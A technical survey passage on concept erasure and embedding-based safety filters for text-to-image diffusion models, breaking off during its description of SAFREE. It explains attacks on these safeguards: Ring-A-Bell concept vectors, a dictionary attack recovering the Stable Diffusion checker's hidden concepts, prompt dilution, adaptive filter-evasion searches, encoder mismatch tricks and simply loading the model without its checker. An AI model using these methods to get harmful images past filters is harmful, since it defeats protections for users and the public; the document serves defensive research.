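# Concept Erasure and Embedding-Space Suppression of Harmful Content in Generative Models: Methods, Attacks and Countermeasures

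## How a prompt becomes an image and what a concept embedding is

Concept erasure and embedding-space suppression are techniques for keeping a generative model from producing particular content, such as nudity, gore, a living artist's style or the face of a named person. A generative model turns a prompt into lists of numbers called vectors, or embeddings, and prompts with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. Embedding-space suppression compares these embeddings with ones that represent unwanted content, or alters them, while the model runs. Concept erasure changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to try to make the model unable to produce the content at all. Most of the research dates from 2023 or later and concerns text-to-image models. Attacks on these defences have developed alongside them and use the same embeddings.

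A "concept" here is, in effect, anything a user can ask a model to depict or express. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses the word for objects such as the Eiffel Tower, painting styles, abstract notions such as freedom, and categories such as violence. A model processes harmful and harmless concepts in the same way, so this section uses a zebra as its example.

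### From words to embeddings

Suppose a user types "a zebra in a meadow" into Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose makers released its weights to the public in 2022. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a start token and an end token. The text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into embeddings, then returns one vector per token. The sequence always has 77 places: the start token, the prompt's tokens, the end token, and padding in any remaining places (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2023, *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*).

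This text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text, pushing each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other images' texts. A photograph of a zebra and the words "a photo of a zebra" therefore end up close together in a shared space. This is useful for safety work because images can be compared with a vector made from words. CLIP makes that comparison with a single vector per text, computed from the end token, while the image generator receives all 77 token vectors.

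The end token matters a great deal for generation too. Ding and colleagues set the attention weights of every word token to zero, so that only the start and end tokens could influence the image, and the images did not get worse. They show this only with example images and give no measurement, so it is hard to say how general the effect is. If it holds generally, blanking out the embedding at the position of "zebra" will not remove the zebra from the image, because the end token still encodes it.

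The same paper also converted photographs into prompts. CLIP's training matches the end token's embedding, after multiplication by a known matrix, to the embedding of the corresponding image. The paper approximately inverted that matrix to turn a photograph's embedding into one the image generator accepts as part of a prompt, then filled every position after the start token with the result. Stable Diffusion produced variations on the photograph with no further training. A picture of a zebra can thus replace the word "zebra" in a prompt, and a defence that only inspects words would miss it.

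### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion builds on the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can decode a latent back into pixels. All the generating happens on the latent. A second network, the denoiser, learns from latents of real images to which the training procedure has added a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$. It has to predict that noise, and training minimises the squared error

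$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the sequence of prompt embeddings and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise, lets the denoiser predict the noise in it, subtracts a little of the prediction and repeats. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, put the usual number of steps at around 50. One pass through the decoder then yields the finished picture.

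The prompt enters the denoiser through layers of cross-attention, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Each location in the latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$). Each of the 77 embeddings supplies a key and a value, computed by multiplying the embedding by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The dot product of a query and a key measures how relevant that embedding is to that location. It is divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted sum of the values. For example, the value for "zebra" can get a large weight where an animal is forming, and the value for "meadow" can get one in the grass beside it. Many erasure methods edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ because the text enters the layer through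 them.

One more ingredient makes the image follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly replaced the conditioning input (for Stable Diffusion, the prompt) with an empty one during training, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the software makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

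$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The first term is the prediction for an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, which the guidance scale $s$ multiplies. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1 the result moves past that prediction. For example, if one entry is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 5 gives 1.7. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. They write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, which is equivalent with $s=1+w$, so different papers can give scales that differ by one for the same amount of guidance. According to *Generative Models* (2026), an overview,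 OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

The bracketed term is useful for suppression because it is a direction, and the sampler can move the latent either way along it. A negative prompt is the simplest way to do this. The software replaces the empty prompt's embeddings with those of, say, "zebra", and every step then moves the latent away from what the denoiser would predict for a zebra.

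### Cosine similarity and projection

Two pieces of vector arithmetic recur in almost every defence and attack. The first is cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point the same way regardless of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. CLIP's training raises the cosine, multiplied by a scaling constant, for matching image-text pairs and lowers it for the others (*Visually Guided Decoding*, 2025). A similarity filter computes the cosine between a prompt's embedding and the embedding of a harmful concept, and blocks the prompt if the cosine exceeds a threshold.

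Orthogonal projection splits a prompt vector $p$ into a part along a concept vector $c$ and a remainder at right angles to $c$. The part along $c$ is $\frac{p\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c$, and subtracting it from $p$ leaves the remainder. For example, if $p=(3,4)$ and $c=(1,1)$, the part along $c$ is $(3.5,\,3.5)$ and the remainder is $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. Because the cosine between $p$ and $c$ is 0.99, the subtraction removes most of the vector, reducing its length from 5 to 0.7. A prompt that only touches on the concept would lose much less.

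If several vectors stand for the concept, they span a concept subspace, and the projection removes all of it at once. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, a method that applies this to prompts while the model runs, write the vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$ and use

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top},\qquad p_{\perp}=(I-P_C)\,p,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The remainder $p_\perp$ has a cosine of exactly zero with every column of $C$.

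That zero applies only to the text vector. The denoiser is a large non-linear network, and stripes may well reach the picture through some direction that no column of $C$ covers. Xie and colleagues state that erasure methods typically assume concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, meaning that each occupies its own directions. How far this assumption holds for a given concept has to be tested, and attacks owe much of their success to cases where it fails.

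### Two ways to build a concept embedding

The simpler way to get a concept embedding is to embed phrases that describe the concept. In Yoon and colleagues' method, the user lists the phrases, and their text-encoder embeddings become the columns of $C$. For the zebra, the phrases might be "zebra", "zebra foal" and "striped wild horse". A description missing from the list isn't covered unless its embedding happens to be a linear combination of the others. The embedding of "zebra" also presumably contains something of grassland and of animals in general, and a projection removes that too.

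The other way compares prompts. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, write $N$ pairs of prompts that mean nearly the same except that one prompt of each pair contains the concept, subtract the embeddings pair by pair, and average:

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(P_i^{\text{with}}\big)-f\big(P_i^{\text{without}}\big)\Big],$$

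where $f$ is the text encoder. With "a zebra in a meadow" against "a meadow", and "a child drawing a zebra" against "a child drawing", the subtraction cancels most of the meadow and the child, and averaging over many pairs washes out what is peculiar to any one of them. Hsu and colleagues argue that the result is free of the influence of context. It does depend on the counterpart, though. If every second prompt had a horse in place of the zebra, one would expect the difference to capture mostly the stripes.

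Both constructions need only a text encoder and some phrases, with no denoiser, images or training. CLIP's text encoder is public, so defenders and attackers can both compute these vectors. Keeping the list of phrases secret helps the defender only a little, since an attacker who writes a different list for the same concept should arrive at a similar direction. Attackers do use difference vectors to search for disguised prompts, which still produce the concept but which a defence treats as harmless. However, Yoon and colleagues point out that even a disguised prompt that looks like gibberish to a person has to pass through the text encoder, where a defence can examine its embedding.

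### Where a defence can act and what an attacker can reach

A defence can intervene at six points between the typed prompt and the picture.

| Point on the path | What a defence does there | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rejects the text or rewrites it, for example with a language model | No |
| Text encoder | Retrains it so that "zebra" gets the embedding of something harmless | Yes |
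| Embeddings | Compares them with a concept embedding, or projects the concept out | No |
| Denoiser weights | Edits or retrains the cross-attention matrices or other layers | Yes |
| Guidance | Adds a term that steers each step away from the concept | No |
| Finished image | Runs a classifier on the picture and withholds it | No |

Run-time suppression changes embeddings or guidance during generation without changing the weights, while concept erasure changes the text encoder or the denoiser. Some surveys define these terms differently. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use "concept erasure" for both. They also note that an altered text encoder has the practical advantage of being transferable to any other image model that uses CLIP.

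The last column of the table matters because of who runs the model. On a company's server, a prompt check or an image classifier is out of the user's hands. On the user's own computer it is a few lines of code that the user can delete, and only a change to the weights travels with the downloaded file. What an attacker can do therefore depends on access, which comes in roughly these degrees:

- **Prompts only.** The attacker types text into a service and sees the images or the refusals.
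- **The text encoder.** The attacker also has a copy of the encoder, or of a similar one, and can compute embeddings offline. Ring-A-Bell, the attack by Hsu and colleagues, needs no more than this, and prepares its prompts without a single query to the model it targets.
- **Several weighted prompts at once.** The attacker can combine prompts with positive or negative weights, as some interfaces allow. Kim and Qi describe an attack that rebuilds an erased concept from such combinations.
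- **Own images or embeddings.** The interface accepts a reference picture, or a vector in place of a word. An attacker can then feed in a learned embedding, which is a vector found by optimisation and may correspond to no word at all.
- **Full weights.** The attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser, switch off anything outside the weights and train the model further.

A black-box attack only queries the model, while a white-box attack also uses its weights or gradients. Hsu and colleagues classify their attack as black-box even though it uses a text encoder, because the encoder doesn't have to be the target model's. They first derive a white-box version, which needs both the defended model's weights and the undefended original, which must have a similar architecture so that the two models' noise predictions are comparable.

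Kim and Qi divide attacks by whether they need access to the denoiser, and say such access is rare in the real world. That is true of hosted services, but not of Stable Diffusion, the model on which most of these defences run, because anyone can download it, including the undefended original.

### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the suppressed concept, as judged by a stated detector. This definition doesn't specify what counts as an attempt. If a prompt yields the concept in one image out of ten, counting each image as an attempt gives a rate of 10%. Generating ten images per prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any of them shows the concept gives about 65%, provided the images are independent. Kim and Qi define a closely related measure, the "erasure success rate", as the fraction of generated images in which a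 classifier still finds the erased concept. Despite the name, a lower value means better erasure.

The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, an open-source image classifier that looks for exposed body parts. Each study decides which parts count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. They combined NudeNet with Q16, a classifier for a wider range of offensive images, and treated a picture as inappropriate if either one flagged it. They warn that Q16 flags many innocent pictures, and they estimate the combined false-positive rate at about 9%, which is also the rate they measured under their strongest defence. A measured rate of 9% may therefore mean that almost none of the images are inappropriate, and a measured rate of 39% for an undefended model would mean a true rate nearer 33%, if the detector misses nothing.

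A defence can also cause collateral damage, that is, a loss of quality or of unrelated concepts. Two automatic measures are standard. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained classifier turns every image into a feature vector, and the distance depends on the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

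Lower is better. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, often rescaled, and higher is better. (Some papers report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.) Researchers usually compute both metrics using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

These numbers need careful interpretation. With the strongest setting of the run-time defence that Schramowski and colleagues tested, FID rose 30%, from 14.43 to 18.76, while the CLIP distance barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. Yet when they asked people to compare the images, about 64% judged the defended model's to be as good or better. Averages over everyday captions can also hide damage to concepts similar to the erased one. A model with zebras erased might draw worse horses, and few COCO captions would reveal it. Kim and Qi warn that erasing Van Gogh may likewise alter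 the styles of other artists, an effect that they say existing evaluations have hardly studied.

The most common source of test prompts is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues released with their defence. It has 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers searched Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, for 26 phrases related to these categories and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each phrase. Lexica ranks images by how similar they are to the search phrase in CLIP's space, so the wording of the prompts did not directly affect the selection. Perspective, an automatic scorer of offensive language, rates only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

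With ten images generated per prompt, 39% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images on I2P were nevertheless inappropriate, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A list of forbidden words would have caught very little of this. The 39% is not the rate in ordinary use, since the prompts were selected because they, or similar ones, had already led to such images. The prompts are also not attacks, because nobody wrote them to get past a defence. Papers that report results "on I2P" often use only part of it. Hsu and colleagues, for instance, kept 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. They chose the nudity prompts for their high rate of nude images, which makes their subset much harder than the full set.

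Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from August 2022, but most erasure experiments still use it or its close relatives, which at least keeps the results comparable. Its training data came from a collection of 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, and its makers did not exclude images that the collection's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. It can therefore generate much that a defender might want to remove. It is also simpler than later models. *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023) describes a successor with a denoiser three times as large and a second text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the older denoiser design with a transformer. A defence that edits one text encoder or particular layers of the old denoiser needs at least some rework before it applies to either model, and its success on version 1.4 is weak evidence of how well it would work on them.

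## Blocking inputs and outputs that resemble a harmful concept

The simplest use of a concept embedding is to block whatever comes too close to it. A similarity filter can check a prompt or a finished image $x$ in this way against a stored list of concept embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_n$:

$$\text{block } x\quad\text{if}\quad \cos\big(f(x),c_i\big)>\tau_i\ \text{ for some } i,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $\tau_i$ the threshold for concept $i$. The defender computes the concept embeddings once, in advance. Each check then costs one pass through the encoder and a few dot products, and if the filter shares the generator's text encoder, even that pass is free for prompts. The generator itself stays as it was.

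### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a service bans zebras and filters finished pictures. The scores below are invented.

| Picture | Cosine with "zebra" | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.22 | Threshold 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a zebra | 0.29 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Horse behind a slatted fence | 0.25 | blocked | blocked | shown |
| Zebras far off in tall grass | 0.23 | blocked | blocked | shown |
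| Striped sofa | 0.20 | blocked | shown | shown |
| Busy street with a zebra on a billboard | 0.19 | blocked | shown | shown |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.11 | shown | shown | shown |

The lowest threshold catches all three zebra pictures but also blocks the horse and the sofa. The middle one misses the billboard and still blocks the horse. The highest blocks nothing harmless but misses two of the three zebra pictures. No threshold classifies all six pictures correctly, because the horse scores higher than two of the zebra pictures. Only a better embedding could fix that.

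The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how rare the banned content is. If one picture in a thousand shows a zebra, a filter that catches every zebra and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will block about ten harmless pictures for each zebra.

Real classifiers make both errors too. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) describe *GuardPaint*, a system that inspects half-finished images. They report that its classifier found 78% of the nude images in the test set, and that 90% of the images it labelled as nude were nude. The second figure would be lower on a service where nudity is rarer than in the test set.

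### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-known similarity filter is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022. Its developers published the code without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how it operates from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker passes each finished image through CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with fixed CLIP text embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts. If the cosine similarity with any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22 because CLIP's cosine similarities between images and texts tend to be low even for a good match.

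The checker also has a second tier of three "special care" concepts. An image close to one of these isn't blocked for that reason alone, but it makes the checker lower the thresholds for the other 17. Another setting in the code, zero by default, shifts all the thresholds together. In a blog post about the release, Boykis (2022) quotes the developers' comment on this setting, which warns that a stronger filter is more likely to block benign images. She describes the tuning as very manual.

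The developers had published the 17 concepts only as vectors, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, which is also used to recover weak passwords from their hashes. They ran CLIP's text encoder over lists of common English words, profanities, body parts and names of online forums, and looked for embeddings with a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to a published vector. Single words that came close also helped them guess phrases. The encoding took about a minute on one rented graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near matches for the other two, with cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. A plain list later found in an unlinked code repository confirmed the result.

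All 17 concepts concerned sex and nudity, and the three special-care concepts were depictions of children. The list didn't cover violence or gore, and the researchers easily generated both. The special-care tier didn't block violent images of children, because it only tightens thresholds for sexual concepts. Developers who relied on the checker to stop "unsafe" images could not have learned about these gaps from the documentation.

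The checker was also unreliable on the content it did cover. CLIP represents a whole image as one vector, so adding unrelated detail moves that vector away from the banned concept, much as the billboard lowered the zebra's score in the table above. Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. One diluted prompt got past the checker about half the time. They suggest checking parts of the image separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

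The checker sometimes blocked harmless images. When the same researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users complained that the checker had blocked images of chest X-rays and of an astronaut on a horse. Schramowski and colleagues left the checker out of their own evaluation because of its high false-positive rate.

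### Latent Guard and learned comparisons

Checking the prompt saves the computation of generating an image that would then be blocked, but CLIP's raw cosine similarities work badly for this check. A prompt such as "a zebra drinking at a river at dawn, oil painting" mostly describes other things, so its embedding may be no closer to "zebra" than the embeddings of many harmless prompts.

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) therefore adds a small trained layer on top of the generator's text encoder. The layer uses cross-attention, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt's tokens. When the filter compares the prompt above with "zebra", the layer can give the word "zebra" a large weight and "oil painting" a small one. The layer outputs an embedding $h_{p,c}$ of prompt $p$ that depends on the concept $c$. The filter blocks the prompt if $h_{p,c}$ is close enough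 to the concept's own embedding $h_c$ for any $c$ on the list. Because the layer learns to match prompts with concepts in general, a defender can add a concept to the list without retraining.

The researchers created training data by having a language model write prompts around harmful concepts and then rewrite each one without the harm, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training pulls a harmful prompt's embedding towards its concept and pushes away the harmless counterpart and prompts from other examples. Without the harmless counterparts in training, the AUC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5.

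The full dataset has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained the filter on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing. The following accuracies are for those 145, which were on the filter's list but not in its training data. Half of the test prompts are harmless, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Filter | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Disguised prompt |
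|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| Raw CLIP cosine | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.533 |
| Language model | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |

The word list performs best when the prompt contains a listed word and is useless otherwise. The language model does better than Latent Guard on disguised prompts, but it has seven billion parameters and takes 0.38 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard's layer has 1.3 million parameters and adds about a millisecond for a list of 578 concepts.

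The disguised prompts in this test are easier for an embedding filter to detect than their name suggests. Liu and colleagues made them by replacing the concept word with tokens chosen to keep the text encoder's embedding nearly the same. This gets a prompt past a word list but preserves the information that Latent Guard uses. The researchers also tried prompts from three other attacks, on which accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.87. Neither those prompts nor the disguised ones were optimised against the filter itself.

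Threshold choice also accounts for some of the errors. On the 578 training concepts, the AUC for prompts that name the concept is 0.985, yet the accuracy is only 0.868. The researchers used one threshold for all the test sets, and a threshold that suits one set will be too strict or too lax for another.

The filter was less accurate on prompts from outside the dataset. On a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless COCO captions, its AUC fell to 0.749 and its accuracy fell to 0.701 even with a threshold tuned for that mixture. The filter reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 36.5% to 6.6%, but this measure counts a blocked prompt as a safe image, so a filter that blocks too much can still score well.

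Latent Guard is also limited by its list of concepts. On another outside dataset, removing half of the concepts lowered accuracy from 0.794 to 0.600, and keeping only a tenth lowered it to 0.548, not much better than guessing. The filter generalises much better to new wordings of a listed concept than to unlisted concepts.

### SafeGuider and the end token

The filter in *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes only the embedding of the prompt's end token, which a three-layer network turns into a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 0.5 or less counts as unsafe. The filter is strictly a classifier, since it does not compare the prompt with a list of stored concepts, but it relies on the same assumption that harmful prompts occupy their own region of embedding space.

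Qi and colleagues chose the end token because it summarises the prompt. They tested two sets of prompts, one harmless and one made of attacks, and found that in every prompt the end token drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. They also compared the end-token embeddings of harmless captions with those of two kinds of attack, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. The discrepancy was 0.496 for attacks that replace explicit words with innocent-looking ones and 0.993 for attacks that insert odd strings of tokens. Strings that look meaningless to a person can therefore make a prompt's embedding stand out from those of harmless captions.

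Qi and colleagues trained the network on about 80% of a collection of 19,860 embeddings: 9,275 from harmless captions, 8,585 from word-substitution attacks and 2,000 from token-string attacks. On the rest, the network missed about 1% to 2% of the harmful prompts. On separate attack sets not used in training, it missed between nearly zero (Ring-A-Bell) and 5.48% (the sexual prompts in I2P). They also ran existing filters on the same data, and the comparison shows the tradeoff between missing harmful prompts and blocking harmless ones.

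| Filter | Sexual I2P prompts that got through | COCO captions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 0.15% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 40.28% | 0.57% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 47.66% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 35.13% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 0.15% |

The two commercial services at the top classify prompts by their wording, which is mostly inoffensive in I2P, so their poor results are unsurprising. GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn embeddings back into text, misses fewer prompts but blocks nearly half of ordinary captions. The old safety checker blocks few captions, which suggests that its false alarms cluster around particular subjects.

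SafeGuider lets through by far the fewest harmful prompts and ties with Microsoft's service for the fewest blocked captions. But the test of harmless prompts is weak because they are all captions of photographs, as they were in training. People who use image generators write prompts that list styles, artists and lighting effects, and many of the harmful prompts do the same. The network may therefore have learned in part to tell captions from typical image-generator prompts. Testing it on harmless prompts written in that style would check for this.

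The harmful prompts in such tests are also out of date. *InGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, measured how often older test prompts still yield pornographic images on five recent open models. The rate was between 3% and 16% for I2P's prompts in that category, depending on the model, and between 45% and 60% for Ring-A-Bell's. A filter that blocks nearly all of these I2P prompts on such a model is mostly blocking requests that would have produced nothing pornographic.

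Alibaba's team built a new set of 10,000 prompts from real images, with harmless ones written to be close to the boundary. One harmless prompt asks for a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the banned cartoon cat Doraemon but isn't him. Their system classifies prompts by the average of the generator's own token embeddings, with blocking thresholds set separately for each model. Together with two later safeguards, this classifier reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% across the five models. The combined system also disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional pair of prompt and image filters. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the prompt classifier contributes.

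SafeGuider has a second stage for prompts that fail the check. It measures how much the safety score rises when each token is left out, then searches for a set of remaining tokens that scores at least 0.8 and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original embedding. The user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal. This stage removed 82–93% of the nudity that the test prompts otherwise produced, and added about 12 seconds per prompt on average.

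### Whether evading the filter weakens the image

A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Qi and colleagues argue that such an attacker has conflicting aims because the filter and the denoiser receive the same prompt embedding. The embedding must carry harmful meaning for the denoiser to produce a harmful image, but the filter blocks embeddings that carry that meaning.

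They tested this by giving an existing prompt-search attack a combined objective,

$$L=(1-\delta)\,L_{\text{image}}+\delta\,L_{\text{filter}},$$

where the first term rewards prompts that should yield the harmful image, the second rewards prompts that pass SafeGuider, and $\delta$ sets the balance. They counted an attempt as a success only if the prompt passed and the image was harmful. With all the weight on the image, 0.46% of attempts succeeded, the same as without any adaptation. With all the weight on the filter, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those gave a harmful image, for an overall rate of 0.98%. The best compromise reached 1.84%. Against the undefended model the original prompts had succeeded 87.22% of the time.

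These numbers support the argument for the case tested. But 1.84% is about one prompt in 54, which matters if an attacker can submit hundreds. The figure also comes from only one search method, and a better one might succeed more often.

In a simplified model, the conflict between evading the filter and producing a harmful image depends on the angle between two directions. Suppose the harm in the image is proportional to $g\cdot e$, where $e$ is the prompt's embedding and $g$ a fixed direction, and the filter measures $f\cdot e$. An attacker who moves $e$ by one unit at right angles to $f$ leaves the filter's measurement unchanged and can raise the harm by as much as $\|g\|\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. If the two directions coincide, the gain is zero, and the attacker cannot raise the harm without also raising the filter's measurement. At 30 degrees, the attacker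 keeps half of the gain available with no filter. Real networks are not linear and not every embedding corresponds to a prompt, but it still matters how closely the filter's measurement matches what the denoiser responds to.

Even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeGuider's filter checks only the end-token vector, one of the 77 vectors that the denoiser receives. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could pass the filter by replacing the end-token vector in a harmful prompt's embeddings with one from a harmless prompt. They dismiss this attack because no typed prompt would produce that combination. That is a good reason for a service that accepts only text, but not for one where users can supply embeddings directly.

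*MacPrompt* (2026) presents an attack based on substitute wordings. Its prompts were clearly separated from the originals in text-embedding space, yet they produced closely similar images. This is another reason for doubt, since harmful content can evidently survive a large change in the embedding. A trained classifier might still catch prompts like these.

The argument is weakest when the filter and the generator use different encoders. Suppose the generator's encoder has learned that "punda milia" is Swahili for zebra and the filter's encoder has not. The prompt "punda milia in a meadow" then produces a zebra and passes the filter, so the two aims do not conflict. Any two encoders with different training will have some mismatches of this kind, and an attacker can search for them systematically.

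This matters for SafeGuider because its developers propose using it with models whose own encoder is unavailable, by running prompts through a separate copy of CLIP. They ran all their adaptive attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses the same encoder as the filter, so the low success rates don't show how well the filter would resist such attacks when it relies on a separate encoder. They also tested the filter on Flux.1, a newer model with two text encoders, CLIP and T5, after retraining the filter's network for T5. It let through 6.44% of the sexual I2P prompts, but those prompts were not adapted to the filter.

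Using the generator's own encoder avoids the mismatch, which is one of the reasons *InGuard* gives for its design. However, each new encoder requires new training. When Liu and colleagues retrained Latent Guard for the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on disguised prompts about the training concepts fell from 0.829 to 0.702.

### Why open weights need something else

All of this assumes that the filter runs, which a company can ensure only on its own server. A filter there has real advantages: it leaves the model's quality alone, and the company can update it in an afternoon. (Latent Guard's layer took half an hour to train on one graphics card.)

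Users running Stable Diffusion on their own machines have never needed an attack to remove its safety checker, because the standard software library for running the model has an option to load it without the checker. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a course by the teaching group fast.ai, recommends the option for experiments but warns against using it in anything public. Users troubled by false alarms got the same advice in the Hugging Face thread about X-rays, so an overcautious filter gives people with innocent aims a reason to switch it off.

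Rando and colleagues concluded that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. Doing this for an existing model is expensive because the model has to be retrained. If someone deletes the filter, the model can still produce everything the filter blocked, so a developer who wants to publish the weights has to change how the model itself responds to a harmful prompt.

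## Removing the harmful part of a prompt while the image is generated

A company that runs the model on its own server can accept a harmful prompt instead of refusing it, and change the embeddings or the guidance so that the model generates a harmless image. Suppressing another concept this way usually takes a few keywords and no training. Like a filter, this method can't replace permanent edits to the weights when users run the model themselves.

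The methods differ mainly in where they subtract the concept. Some change the prompt's embeddings before the denoiser receives them. Others leave the embeddings unchanged and steer the latent away from the concept during denoising.

### SAFREE and the projection of single tokens

SAFREE uses the matrix $P_C$ described earlier, which projects onto the subspace spanned by a list of keyword embeddings. Applying $I-P_C$ to every token would take something out of all of them, so Yoon and colleagues first look for the tokens that tie the prompt to the concept. They leave out each token $i$ in turn, average the embeddings of the others into a vector $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measure how much of that vector lies outside the subspace:

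$$d_i=\big\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|.$$

If $d_i$ is large, the prompt lies further from the concept without token $i$, which suggests that the token was pulling it there. The method flags token $i$ when $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average of the other distances. Yoon and colleagues kept this 1% for all concepts. Each flagged token then gets a new embedding,

$$p_i'=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p_i,$$

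where $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects onto the span of the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. The inner projection removes the concept. The outer one moves the result back among the combinations of embeddings that the prompt already contains, because an embedding foreign to the prompt tends to spoil the picture. The other tokens keep their embeddings.

The researchers compared this gentler edit with blanking the flagged tokens. Blanking produced slightly worse images for ordinary captions (an FID of 37.6 versus 36.5, measured against the undefended model's own images). It suppressed nudity somewhat better on one of two sets of attack prompts and about equally well on the other, so the gentler edit's advantage is mainly in image quality.

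The last decision is how long the edit applies. SAFREE uses the modified embeddings up to step $t'$, rounded to a whole number, and the original ones after that, with

$$t'=10\cdot\sigma\big(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

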